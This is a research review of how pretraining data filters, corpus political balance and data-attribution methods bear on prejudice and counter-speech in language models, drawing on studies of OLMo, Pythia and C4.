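A filter may also remove a reply because the reply really is abusive. Hickey and colleagues used a fine-tuned language model to find counter-speech in 104 hate subreddits and scored its toxicity with Perspective API. It was less toxic than the hate speech, but 88% more toxic than replies in the same forums that were neither hateful nor counter-speech, and more than four times as toxic as the average reply in comparable ordinary forums. Quoted slurs don't seem to explain the high scores, which barely changed when the researchers removed quoted text and replaced common slurs with neutral words. About a fifth of the replies that the model labelled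 as counter-speech were something else, which could have raised or lowered the average, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

This makes the error rates in the previous section look too low. Experts wrote the replies to hate that Gligorić and colleagues tested, and they are presumably more polite than people arguing on Reddit. Bluntness may also have opposite effects on different filters. Classifiers made fewer mistakes on replies to misinformation that used words like "fake" or "lies", because these made the disagreement plain, but the same words could easily raise a toxicity score.

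Hickey and colleagues found that mild counter-speech was more likely to draw a toxic response than other equally mild replies. If a filter scores whole threads, it can remove even polite counter-speech because of the abuse that follows.

### Quality filters keep most of the hate

Many developers also filter for quality, usually by favouring pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. This seems to leave most hateful text in place. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their pages into three groups by how well a model trained on high-quality text could predict them. The neural detector flagged 5.8% of the best group as hateful and 5.7% of the worst. The statistical detector flagged 3.5% of the best group and 5.1% of the worst, so the rate in the best group was still about two-thirds of the rate in the worst.

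*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reports a starker result for sentences that mention well-known people. A filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. Another, modelled on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, so the flagged share rose by about a quarter. Given the error rates above, some of the flagged sentences may be counter-speech, so quality filtering could be keeping both prejudiced text and replies to it.

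### Whose words disappear

People in the attacked groups write some of the counter-speech, and much of the rest names those groups. A filter that removes text by or about a group is therefore likely to remove replies that defend it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier applied seven filters to 2024 samples of Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people, and compared whose mentions were removed. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. All five filters aimed at harm removed mentions of women at the highest rate, although the differences were tiny for Perspective API. Pornography explains part of the pattern, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation removed most often among Western women. The study counts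 only named individuals, so it excludes sentences about "women" or "migrants" in general.

The text removed depends heavily on the filter. "Slave" and "married to" were among the most frequent matches for a word list intended to catch hate speech, so the list would remove some historical writing and some wedding announcements. Of two toxicity classifiers that developers have used on well-known open corpora, one flagged only 36% of the sentences that the other flagged.

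Writing can also be lost from a corpus because of its dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. A classifier found it in no more than 0.18% of the pages in any corpus, and in only 0.007% in one. C4's word list cut the number of such pages from 447,000 to 281,000, a fall of 37%, compared with 8% for all pages. Of 16 more recent filters, 13 were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language. These counts are rough, because native speakers found features of the variety in fewer than half of the pages they checked, and some of the rest were lists of artists or search terms. The counts also include song lyrics and corporate imitations. Still, a reply to a racist post seems less likely to reach the model if an African American writer makes it in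 this variety than if a journalist makes the same point in mainstream English.

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues at IBM (2025) tried a more selective approach in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They measured regard, which is whether a sentence portrays a group positively, negatively or neutrally. Their software first checks that a word such as "Asian" refers to people rather than, say, cuisine, and then classifies the regard. In a sample of Common Crawl, over 20% of the sentences that used "white" as a label for people were negative, the highest share for any racial or ethnic label, and they often included words like "supremacist". The researchers then deleted negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of the sentences about each group. The probability of "terrorist" appearing in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its earlier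 level, while "hospitality" became slightly more common.

This method spares some counter-speech that a word list would delete. In the paper's examples, it keeps a sentence that begins "Not every white person is racist", which the classifier labels neutral, but deletes a news report of three white men making racist comments as they assaulted someone. That report documents racism, so removing it because it reflects badly on white people seems unlikely to make a corpus less prejudiced. The high negative share for "white" may come partly from people condemning white supremacists. The team did not pretrain a model on the rebalanced text, so its effect on what a model learns is unknown.

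### From the web's balance to the corpus's

The error rates that Gligorić and colleagues measured make it possible to estimate what a filter would do to the 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals, if it judged each separately:

| Filter | Attacks left | Rebuttals left | Attacks as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| ToxiGen classifier | 467 | 302 | 61% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 220 | 320 | 41% |
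| GPT-4 | 120 | 364 | 25% |
| GPT-4, taught use and mention | 134 | 394 | 25% |

A filter can remove counter-speech without tilting a corpus towards prejudice. Perspective API would delete a fifth of the rebuttals but nearly two-thirds of the attacks, so rebuttals would make up a larger share of what remained. The ToxiGen classifier would delete almost a quarter of each and leave the balance unchanged. Teaching GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention would keep 30 more rebuttals and 14 more attacks, with little change in the ratio. The underlying rates have error margins of up to ten percentage points, and rude replies would be deleted more often than the experts' replies were.

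Filtering by page and filtering by site have different effects. If every attack shared a page with its rebuttals, deleting those pages would remove both. In the version of the example where one forum holds 540 of the attacks and 40 of the rebuttals, banning the forum leaves 60 attacks and 360 rebuttals, so the share of attacks falls from 60% to 14%. The ban also removes every example of someone objecting in the forum's style. If context determines what a model learns, those 40 rebuttals may have been the ones that mattered most for forum-style prompts.

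Filtering also changes the kind of attacks and rebuttals in a corpus, which the ratio between them doesn't show. Toxicity filters mostly catch slurs and open abuse, so the attacks that remain are likely to be polite or implicit. The rebuttals that remain probably don't quote the attack and appear on respectable sites. A model could therefore be trained on plenty of polite prejudice and few explicit answers to it, even if rebuttals outnumber attacks in the corpus.

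For most commercial models, outsiders can't check how much attacking and rebutting text the training data held or what the filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all. In the reports for DeepSeek-V3 and an early version of Claude, for example, they found no mention of a method for removing harmful text from pretraining data. Comparing a model's stance with the balance of its corpus therefore requires using one of the few models whose developers have released the filtered text, or using the unfiltered web as a stand-in.

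## Whether the balance of a corpus matches the stance of its model

On political questions, open models usually lean the same way as the text they trained on. The large web corpora also share a lean, which weakens this as evidence that a model's stance follows the balance of its corpus. Models' stereotypes tend to follow how often words occur together in their corpora, and changing the mix of training text has had small and inconsistent effects on them. None of the studies below counted attacks on groups and the rebuttals to them, so their results are only indirect evidence about counter-speech.

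### Eight policy issues

The most detailed comparison is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which covers three open model families whose training corpora don't overlap. OLMo 3 trained on Dolma 3 and then on Dolmino 3, a smaller and more carefully filtered corpus. Falcon2 trained on RefinedWeb, and Pythia on the Pile.

The corpora were too large to process in full, so the researchers drew uniform random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from each of the others. They excluded collections of code and mathematics, as well as text that was not in English. Two mid-sized language models then classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4% of the pretraining documents were left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus,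 by 1.7 to 1 in Dolmino 3 and 2.6 to 1 in the Pile. The real imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

To measure stance, GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy issues:

- an expanded welfare state
- an open foreign policy
- expanded environmental protection
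- a liberal society, meaning civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights
- law and order
- a liberal economic policy, meaning free markets and deregulation
- a restrictive financial policy, meaning budget cuts and debt reduction
- a restrictive migration policy

With $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing documents, the score for an issue is

$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

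The score runs from −1 to 1, and the 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals in the earlier example would score 0.2. In the Pile, 2,697 documents support a liberal society and 887 oppose it, which gives 0.51. For restrictive migration, 459 documents are in favour and 533 are against, which gives −0.07. The labels follow the overall thrust of a document, so an article that quotes an attack on migrants in order to condemn it should count against the attack. This means the score measures balance, not association. Individual labels are often wrong, and the classifier's average precision was 78% on 200 documents that people had also labelled.

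For the models' side of the comparison, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in six wordings and 12 prompt formats and sampled 30 answers each time, for 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging the answers by issue gave each model eight scores, which they correlated with the eight scores of its training text:

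| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, final chat version | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
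| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The correlations average 0.88, but five of the seven come from OLMo 3. Pythia's is not statistically significant. Pythia was also the only model that slightly favoured restrictive migration, although its training corpus, the Pile, leans slightly against it. Ceron and colleagues attribute this result to how often Pythia failed to answer in a usable form. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether the Pile's balance shaped the model.

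Post-training did not change the direction of OLMo 3's stances. The SFT data contained less political text than the pretraining corpora, but that text was more one-sided, with left-leaning documents outnumbering right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1. Because the base model already leaned left, the correlation could not rise much.

### What eight points can show

A correlation of 0.88 can arise without a close match on each issue. Supporting four of the eight policies counts as left-wing and supporting the other four as right-wing, and every corpus in the study leans left on all eight. Based on the published document counts, a hypothetical model that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal force would have scores that correlate at 0.90 with the Pile's and at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, slightly higher than Falcon2's correlation with its own corpus. A model could therefore pick up a general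 left-wing lean from any source and appear to have learned the balance on each issue.

The corpora also correlate with one another, at between 0.93 and 0.997, with an average of 0.96. This limits how much a model's match with its own corpus can reveal. If model $M$ correlates with corpus $A$, and corpus $A$ with corpus $B$, then

$$r_{MB} \ \ge\ r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{MA}^2)(1 - r_{AB}^2)}$$

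If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own training corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, the model must correlate with the other corpus at 0.71 or higher. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, so Falcon2 must correlate with the Pile at between 0.84 and 0.91, even though its developers did not train it on the Pile. Ceron and colleagues don't report any comparison between a model and another model's corpus. They chose non-overlapping corpora to show that the left-wing tilt is not peculiar to one dataset, and they succeed. They describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal".

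A sharper test would look at the issues on which the corpora differ. Ceron and colleagues found that on open foreign policy and liberal economic policy, the strength of the stance in Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 differed significantly from that in RefinedWeb and the Pile. If the balance of a corpus determines its model's stance, OLMo 3 and Falcon2 should differ on those two issues in the same direction as their corpora. But how strong a model's stance appears also depends on how well the model follows the prompt, so the comparison would need models of the same design trained on different corpora.

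### Court cases and C4

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, had 32 data points instead of eight. They took questions about US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty, from a survey of the American public. For each case, they searched five open corpora by keyword and used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision. They then asked eight post-trained models for their view of each case 30 times.

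Two versions of an earlier OLMo correlated with their training corpus, Dolma, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than most of those for the eight policy issues, but they are less likely to be due to chance because they cover 32 cases. However, six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, and the same six did so with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. The six included GPT-4o and Gemma, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model trained on a version of OSCAR, did not correlate significantly with OSCAR. These results would be expected if most English-language models learn from much the same web text, so they do not establish whether any model follows the balance of its own corpus.

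The study helps to rule out one alternative explanation, that models simply reflect public opinion. GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo correlated significantly more strongly with those three corpora than with the survey respondents. The evidence is less clear for Llama 3 70B, which correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama 3 70B had also rated the documents, so any slant in its ratings could have made the corpora look closer to its own opinions. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between OLMo's answers and its post-training data, but they could find relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other.

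Two of the cases are closely related to prejudice because they concern whether employers may fire people for being gay or transgender. Dolma's documents supported the rulings that protected those employees, with average ratings of 4.75 and 4.87 out of 5. Text this one-sided can't show what a model learns when attacks and rebuttals are more evenly balanced.

C4 has a similar lean. *From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 topics and found strong progressive leanings on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion rights, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. After comparing the corpus with models' answers and running fine-tuning tests, the researchers concluded that the lean can carry over into models. Ceron and colleagues found a different economic balance in other corpora. In the Pile, for example, 1,680 documents oppose a liberal economic policy and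 only 611 support it. The corpora may account for some of the difference, but so may the choice of questions. The balance on economics depends on which claims researchers count, as would the balance on prejudice.

### Stereotypes appear early in training

Research on stereotypes has mostly measured association. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, and adjusted the sentence probabilities for length. They also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models' scores were unreliable because these models tended to favour a particular answer letter whatever the question.

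In a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, stereotype scores on both tests rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining, and changed little after that. The CrowS-Pairs score went from 46% before training to 57% after 13,000 steps. General language ability improved over the same period, but that alone is weak evidence of a connection, since any two measures that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

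Yahia and colleagues therefore compared the models with their corpora. For each test item, they calculated whether the word for the group had a higher PMI with the stereotyped term or with its opposite, counting two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. For example, one item compares the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" with that of "Italy" and "diligent". After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, they found that items with a stronger stereotyped association in the corpus also tended to produce a stronger stereotyped preference in the model. This correlation was absent before training but consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards, both in OLMo 2 and in a Pythia model of similar size, and it held for most kinds of bias.

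This fits the association prediction best of the three about counter-speech, but it doesn't rule out balance. A text that says Italians are lazy adds to both the association and the case for the claim, so both would rise together if attacks outnumbered rebuttals. The 40-word window treats "Italy is full of lazy people" and "it's a myth that Italy is full of lazy people" identically. To separate the two predictions, researchers would have to sort the co-occurrences into assertions and denials, then check whether the denials also push the model towards the stereotype.

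### Post-training leaves the associations in place

The scores also stayed fairly stable through post-training. To find out whether anything had changed inside the models, Yahia and colleagues added noise to a model's representation of the group word, which disrupts the cue for the stereotype. They then restored the original activations at one word position and layer at a time to see where this brought back the stereotyped preference. The same positions and layers mattered before and after post-training in small versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Activations copied from the base model into the post-trained one, or vice versa, restored the preference about as well as the model's own.

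The strength of the preference did shift a little. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, it fell slightly in all three models.

Yahia and colleagues take these results to suggest that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That claim goes further than the evidence, because they studied ordinary post-training, which may have included little text aimed at stereotypes. The largest model they scored has 13 billion parameters, and the largest whose internals they examined has about 1.5 billion.

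### Twenty-five data recipes

If balance matters, changing the training data should change the scores in a predictable way. Yahia and colleagues examined 25 models that differed only in their training data, each with about 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text. CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% and StereoSet scores from 59.4% to 63.7%, so no model reached the neutral score of 50% on either test.

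Removing Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 corpus moved the gender scores towards neutral on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. The overall scores hardly changed, going from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet. Removing Reddit takes out abuse, the replies to it and everything else people discuss there, and nobody has counted how much of each this corpus contained. Even so, the race results are hard to reconcile with any rule that gives a corpus a single level of prejudice. At the least, such a rule would need a separate balance for each group and trait.

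Five of the recipes mix Dolma 1.7 with another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| 25% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 75% | 63.5% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 61.9% | 59.2% |

If a simple balance rule holds, a model trained on a mixture of two corpora should score between models trained on each corpus alone. The CrowS-Pairs scores follow this pattern. On StereoSet, the 75% mixture scores higher than either pure corpus, but this is not clear evidence against the rule, because each score has a margin of error of about two points and the mixture's interval overlaps those of both pure corpora.

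Chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten Pythia models, each with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.2 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, compared with 1.8 and 1.1 between the 25 recipes. If the larger models vary as much from seed to seed, chance would account for roughly half of the variance between recipes. Scores on small categories vary even more. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, and scores on them varied by 19 points between seeds. It therefore means little that every source the developers removed from Dolma 1.7 seemed to make that category worse.

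A mixture could overshoot even if a model's preference on each pair of sentences perfectly followed the balance of the corpus, because the tests count the pairs on which the model favours the stereotype. Suppose that, as the share of DCLM-Baseline rises, a model switches to the stereotype on one pair at 40% and away from it on another at 90%. It favours the stereotype on both pairs at 75%, but on only one at 0% or 100%. Researchers could check for this by reporting how the probabilities change for each pair.

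Filtering for educational value changed the scores most. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier rated most educational cut the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0% and the StereoSet score from 61.9% to 60.0%. The drop on CrowS-Pairs is well outside the four-point range between seeds, so the choice of data probably can matter. The reason is unclear, because educational pages could contain fewer attacks, more rebuttals, or fewer descriptions of people. Other filters had inconsistent effects. Keeping the top 10% according to a different quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another.

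### More text in a language does not mean fewer stereotypes

Much larger models still produce stereotypes when they write freely. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 650,000 short stories written by 23 recent models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as their religion or job, and left the model to fill in the rest. The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often, and 247 people in the UK judged which of these links reinforced a harmful stereotype. Every model produced 20 to 45 harmful links. For example, 12 of the 23 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often.

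The amount of web text in a language did not clearly predict the number of harmful links found in that language. Across the ten languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its number of distinct harmful links was 0.18 (p = 0.63). Italian had 171 such links, Arabic 157 and English 150, although English has far more text. When a link was counted once for each model that produced it, the correlation was 0.56 (p = 0.10). Ten languages are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship, and the British participants may have overlooked stereotypes more familiar elsewhere.

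This result tests the volume of text rather than its balance. A language with more web text presumably has more attacks and more rebuttals, so even if a model's stance strictly followed the balance of its corpus, it need not vary with the amount of text. The result still counts against the hope that more text alone will dilute stereotypes.

The kinds of stereotype varied more across languages than their number did. About half of the harmful links a model produced appeared in no more than two languages. A link between rural life and illiteracy, for instance, appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. This would be expected if a model given a Hindi prompt draws mainly on what it learned from Hindi text. But the language also changes who the stories are about. Among characters with an identifiable origin, 84% in the Hindi stories were South Asian, compared with 7%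 in the English ones. Some of the differences in stereotypes between languages may therefore arise because the characters differ.

### Two statistics of the same corpus

A model's stance on a stereotype can differ from the associations in its writing. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the same 23 models to judge the links, their ratings broadly agreed with people's, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The models often recognised a stereotype as harmful but still wrote stories that relied on it.

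What a model says about a stereotype and what it writes in stories may depend on different documents. In the samples that Ceron and colleagues took, about 95% of pretraining documents were politically neutral, so they had little or no influence on the stance scores. Those documents still affect which words occur together. A novel about a Jewish banker makes no claim about Jewish people, so it wouldn't count as an attack or a rebuttal, but it strengthens the link between "Jewish" and "banker". If most of the association comes from text like this, adding explicit rebuttals might change what a model says about the stereotype without much effect on the stories it writes.

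The prompts probably matter too. A question about policy resembles passages where people argue about it, so a model that follows context will draw on those arguments. A request for a story, or a sentence like "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", looks more like ordinary description, so the two kinds of test may reflect different parts of the training text.

The Pile is a rough example of a corpus whose balance differs from the stance of its models. Its documents that support a liberal society outnumber those that oppose it by three to one. The ten small Pythia models trained on it nevertheless favoured the stereotype in an average of 58% of StereoSet items, but only 51% of CrowS-Pairs items. Both findings can hold because an article can argue for equal pay without addressing whether girls are soft.

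Explicit rebuttals could push the two measures in opposite directions. In the earlier example, adding 400 rebuttals that quote the claim "G are lazy" would lower the corpus's stance score from 0.20 to −0.14, so that on balance it opposed the claim. The same rebuttals would raise the PMI between "G" and "lazy" from 2.32 to about 2.72. Researchers who tested only stance could therefore disagree with those who tested only association about whether the counter-speech had worked.

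## Tracing prejudiced outputs back to training documents

Data attribution tries to identify the training documents behind a particular output, which comparing a whole corpus with a model can't do. It estimates how the output would change if the model had trained on slightly different text. Results on toxicity suggest that many documents each contribute a little, although errors in the methods can make influence look more widely spread than it is. Attribution could also estimate whether a rebuttal in the training data makes a prejudiced output more or less likely, but no published study appears to have used it for that.

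### Estimating the effect of one document

The most direct way to measure a document's effect is to delete it, train the model again and compare the two models. Doing this for every document in a corpus would take millions of training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model by calculating how that model would change if one document had slightly more weight in training.

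Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a document $z$ on an output as

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L(z)$ is the loss on the document, which is lower the better the model predicts it. The output measure $f$ could be the log-probability of "lazy" after "G are". From right to left, the parts work as follows:

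- The gradient of the training loss, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, is the direction in which the parameters would move if the model were to predict the document worse. The minus sign reverses it, since training makes the model predict the document better.
- The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, adjusts that step for the rest of the corpus. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Where a change would quickly make other documents harder to predict, the inverse shrinks the step.
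- The gradient of the output, $\nabla_\theta f$, converts the adjusted step into a change in the output.

A positive result means that giving the document more weight makes the output more likely.

The 600 attacks and 400 rebuttals make a small worked example. Suppose every attack reads "G are lazy", every rebuttal reads "G are not lazy", and the model has a single parameter, the log-odds of "lazy" over "not" after "G are". Training sets the probability of "lazy" to 60%. At that point the gradient of the output is 0.4 and the Hessian is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The gradient of the loss is −0.4 for an attack and 0.6 for a rebuttal, so the influences are

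$$-0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{0.24} \times (-0.4) = 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{0.24} \times 0.6 = -1$$

Dividing by the 1,000 documents gives the effect of adding one more document. Another attack raises the log-probability of "lazy" by 0.00067, and another rebuttal lowers it by 0.001. Recounting the corpus confirms this. With 601 attacks among 1,001 documents, the probability of "lazy" is 60.04%, and with 600 it is 59.94%.

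### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns, far too large to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the model's layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They still had to compute a gradient for every document they considered, so they searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

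The formula also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the loss. Developers usually stop before that, and many different parameter settings may fit the corpus equally well. For such models, the calculation estimates roughly how a little extra training on the document would change the finished model if a penalty kept its parameters and predictions close to their original values. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations that happen during training. Influence functions might therefore predict the effect of a few more rebuttals reasonably well, but they are poor at predicting how a model would behave if it had seen many more from the start.

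### Obituaries and a glass ceiling

An early application to social bias used word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured whether science words were closer to male words and arts words to female words. The effect size was 1.14, where 0 means no difference.

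Brunet and colleagues estimated how much each article contributed to this bias, then trained new embeddings without the articles that contributed most. Removing the 1,000 articles that most increased the bias, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference. The predicted bias after each removal correlated almost perfectly with the actual bias ($r^2$ of at least 0.985).

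Counting which words occur together worked much less well than using influence functions. In a smaller corpus of Wikipedia articles in simple English, removing the ten articles that influence functions selected cut the bias by 40%, compared with 4% for the ten that appeared most responsible by co-occurrence counts. Some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

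Few of the articles that increased the bias look prejudiced. The one that increased it most was an obituary of a male astronomer, and another listed new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. Deleting attacks on women from this corpus would not have removed these articles.

The article that reduced the bias most reported on the risks of hormone therapy. The second most influential was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about gaps in pay and recognition. This is the closest thing in the literature to a measured effect for a piece of counter-speech, and the result is encouraging. However, an embedding reflects only which words appear near each other. The astronomy article reduced the bias by putting words for women near "astronomy", and a column arguing that women make poor astronomers would presumably have done the same.

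The test also makes the number of articles that matter look smaller than it is. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their respective lists, and a handful of articles can greatly change a rare word's representation. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to change the score while leaving most of the embedding unchanged.

### Removing half the corpus

Toxicity in a language model proved much harder to remove this way. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of toxic completions to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then used EK-FAC to score every training example by its influence on those completions. Then they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model from scratch.

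Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced toxicity by 33%, but the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 13%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose by 21%.

One explanation is that toxicity comes from so many documents that the remaining half was enough to teach it. This fits what Grosse and colleagues found for other kinds of output, from simple facts to role-play. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. Because they scanned millions of sequences, that 1% is still tens of thousands. In a 52-billion-parameter model, no single sequence they plotted had enough influence for one more copy to multiply an output's probability by 2.7. The 12% and 52% figures leave out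 sequences with negative influence, which would include any rebuttals that worked.

The other explanation is that the scores picked the wrong documents. Coalson and colleagues noticed that high-scoring documents often contained a lot of punctuation and common words like "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. Their comparison with an ordinary toxicity classifier also supports this explanation. When they replaced the examples the classifier had flagged with clean text, the expected maximum toxicity fell by 39%, with almost no loss of fluency. The classifier had an advantage because it also scored the model's output. Still, replacing the examples it flagged worked better than removing half the corpus by influence, so the 33% figure can't be taken as a measure of how widely responsibility is spread.

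### Penalising single tokens

Coalson and colleagues then changed the method in several ways. They subtracted each example's influence on non-toxic completions, which reduces the scores of common words, and they scored each token separately instead of the whole document. They then selected the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, favouring documents with many such tokens, up to a limit of 2% of the corpus. Finally, they kept all the text but reversed the training signal for the selected tokens $T$:

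$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Training minimises this quantity. The first sum is the usual loss. The second is a penalty that grows when the model gives a selected token a high probability, so training pushes that probability down. The penalty strength, $\lambda$, was 1.

The results for Pythia-160M on the full set of prompts were:

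| Training | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Last-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.557 | 0.560 | 25.84 | 45.0% |
| Examples with banned words replaced | 0.413 | 0.390 | 25.63 | 43.3% |
| Examples flagged by a classifier replaced | 0.339 | 0.304 | 25.63 | 44.0% |
| Selected tokens penalised | 0.101 | 0.054 | 26.77 | 43.3% |

The penalty also reduced the subtler toxicity that the ToxiGen classifier is meant to detect. In a model with a billion parameters, the expected maximum toxicity by that measure fell from 0.548 to 0.245, compared with 0.404 when the researchers filtered with a classifier. But fluency declined more in that model, with perplexity rising by 19%. Coalson and colleagues think the small training corpus is a likely reason.

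Training a model not to produce certain words can suppress toxic output whatever its original source, so it doesn't follow that 2% of the tokens cause most of the toxicity. The method also differs from plain removal in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better scoring and how much from the penalty. Low toxicity after pretraining may not be the right goal, since some toxic data might make later detoxification easier.

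For counter-speech, penalising tokens may work better than deleting documents. If the method selected "lazy" in the rebuttal "G are lazy? That's false.", training would make the claim less likely, but the word would stay in the context for later tokens, so the model would still learn to deny the claim once someone had made it. The same penalty might be less helpful in "It's a myth that G are lazy", since it would discourage the model from naming the stereotype even to reject it. It would therefore matter a good deal how often the method selects words inside rebuttals.

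### Influential text often says something else

The documents that lead a model to state a fact often don't state that fact themselves, so the documents behind an output like "G are lazy" may not say so either. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English C4 and developed a method, TrackStar, to search the whole corpus for influential passages. They tested it on thousands of factual prompts, such as one asking which country Carleton College is in.

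They checked whether each retrieved passage stated the fact, then ran a "tail-patch" test, in which they trained the finished model on the passage for a single step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the answer more likely. Many of the passages TrackStar found stated no relevant fact but raised the answer's probability in other ways, for instance by repeating a common name or the usual kind of answer to such a question. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that stated the fact and those that made the answer more likely overlapped more.

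If stereotypes work the same way, searching the training data for prejudiced sentences would miss much of the text that produces stereotyped outputs. Text about lazy members of other groups, or unrelated sentences of the form "they are all lazy", could contribute to the output "G are lazy" without mentioning G. Obituaries of male astronomers are a similar case.

### How far to trust the rankings

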